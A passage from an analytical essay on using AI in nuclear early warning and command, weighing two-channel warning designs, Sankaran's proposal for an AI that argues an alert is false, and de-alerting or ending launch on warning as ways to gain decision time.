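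Scharre replied, in part, that AI lacks training data from nuclear wars. He argued that developers of self-driving cars can learn from real roads and accidents, but that accidents in nuclear command would be too dangerous to learn from in this way. He also pointed to 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators were nominally in control of a highly automated system they did not understand. Scharre was speaking in January 2025. AI has become far more capable since then, but data from nuclear crises is still scarce.

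The two sides disagree less than their debate suggested. Scharre accepted autopilots and simple automatic checks, and Mineiro accepted that people must make the judgements. They still disagree about whether machine-learning software should influence the assessment of an attack. The two-channel design lets it do so as a second opinion. This sacrifices some of the speed Mineiro wanted and does not fully meet Scharre's objection, because a frightened officer may still follow the AI.

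AI would probably save less time than promised. On Blair's timeline, satellites detect a launch at about minute one and the crews report by minute four, so faster classification could save at most three minutes at that stage. Software cannot make radar detection happen sooner, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. Three minutes would still matter a great deal to a president who has about seven after the briefing. But under a two-source rule, the options would remain unavailable until the radars reported, so leaders could use the saved minutes for phone calls and questions but not to decide earlier. Scharre also cautioned that an early prediction may only add to the confusion if leaders don't know whether to trust it.

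McGuire's cost-benefit test can also be applied to the other forms of separation. Labels take up some of analysts' time on quiet days but none during an alarm. Separate networks could deprive leaders of intelligence they need, though a one-way link inwards would let much of it through. The two-source rule can delay a true warning, and against missiles from a nearby submarine the delay could use up all the available time. The objection that separation would make a country less safe therefore applies mainly to the two-source rule, and only if the country plans to launch before the incoming warheads land.

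### AI that looks for a false alarm

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) expected AI to speed up an already fast warning system only slightly. He proposed using it instead to make the best possible case that an alert is false. Developers would train the program on past false alarms, and it would examine each new alert from several angles. Petrov and Perroots did something like this by instinct in 1983, and Sankaran wanted officers to have more than instinct to rely on.

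Sankaran does not discuss the risk that a program built to find reasons for doubt could also find them in a real attack. If the program made a convincing case in 90% of false alarms but only 10% of real attacks, that case would be good evidence of a false alarm. Officers would learn nothing from the program if it made an equally convincing case every time. Developers would have to measure both rates, but there are too few well-documented false alarms to train or test a program properly. An attacker who knew which reasons persuaded officers could also try to supply them.

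These problems are manageable if the program has to give reasons that people can check, such as "the satellite is looking almost directly at the sun", rather than only an 85% probability of a false alarm. The program should also have no power to cancel an alert. A country whose submarines could still retaliate has good reason to want such a program, because it could lose its ICBMs if it wrongly waited but would start a nuclear war if it wrongly launched.

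### More time to decide

A leader who does not have to decide within minutes can wait for radar data and check where a claim came from. Kimball therefore proposes moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation as well as physical separation. The European Leadership Network favours de-alerting, or making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing a necessary part away from the missile. Lin notes that a country without silo-based ICBMs would have no need to launch them on warning, though he does not say whether the United States should give them up. Even Hruby and Miller, who see benefits in AI, write that faster warning is not necessarily the best way to gain decision time.

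Ending launch on warning would protect against a false missile alarm better than any change to the software. If a president would never launch before the first explosions, a false alarm would end by itself after about 30 minutes, when nothing had landed. Radar data would arrive long before anyone needed it, so the two-source rule would not delay a response. Errors in the AI channel, the conventional channel or both would frighten people but would not start a war.

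The main objections concern deterrence and survival. Chambers and colleagues argue that an attacker has less reason to strike at silos if the missiles might be launched before its warheads arrive. A country with few submarines or mobile launchers would also risk losing most of its force. In a crisis, a country that puts back the parts it removed to de-alert its missiles may appear to be preparing an attack. If the missiles are still ready to fire, a president who has promised to wait could break the promise during an alarm.

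Waiting also works only if leaders and their communications survive the first explosions. Hays writes that the United States must still be able to use airborne command posts and hardened equipment to find out which submarines, missiles and bombers it has left. Hruby and Miller describe AI software that could reroute messages when an attack damages the network, and they consider it likely to be stabilising. A government that expects its orders to get through after an attack has less reason to give them early. In this case, more AI inside NC3 would make it safer to wait, as long as the software only carried orders and could not create them.

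Weeks of faulty AI-processed intelligence could convince a leader that a rival was about to strike. The leader might then attack first, without any missile alarm, so extra minutes to respond to an alarm would not help. Slower missiles would delay the attack, but someone would have to trace the intelligence back to its raw data to show that the reason for attacking was wrong.
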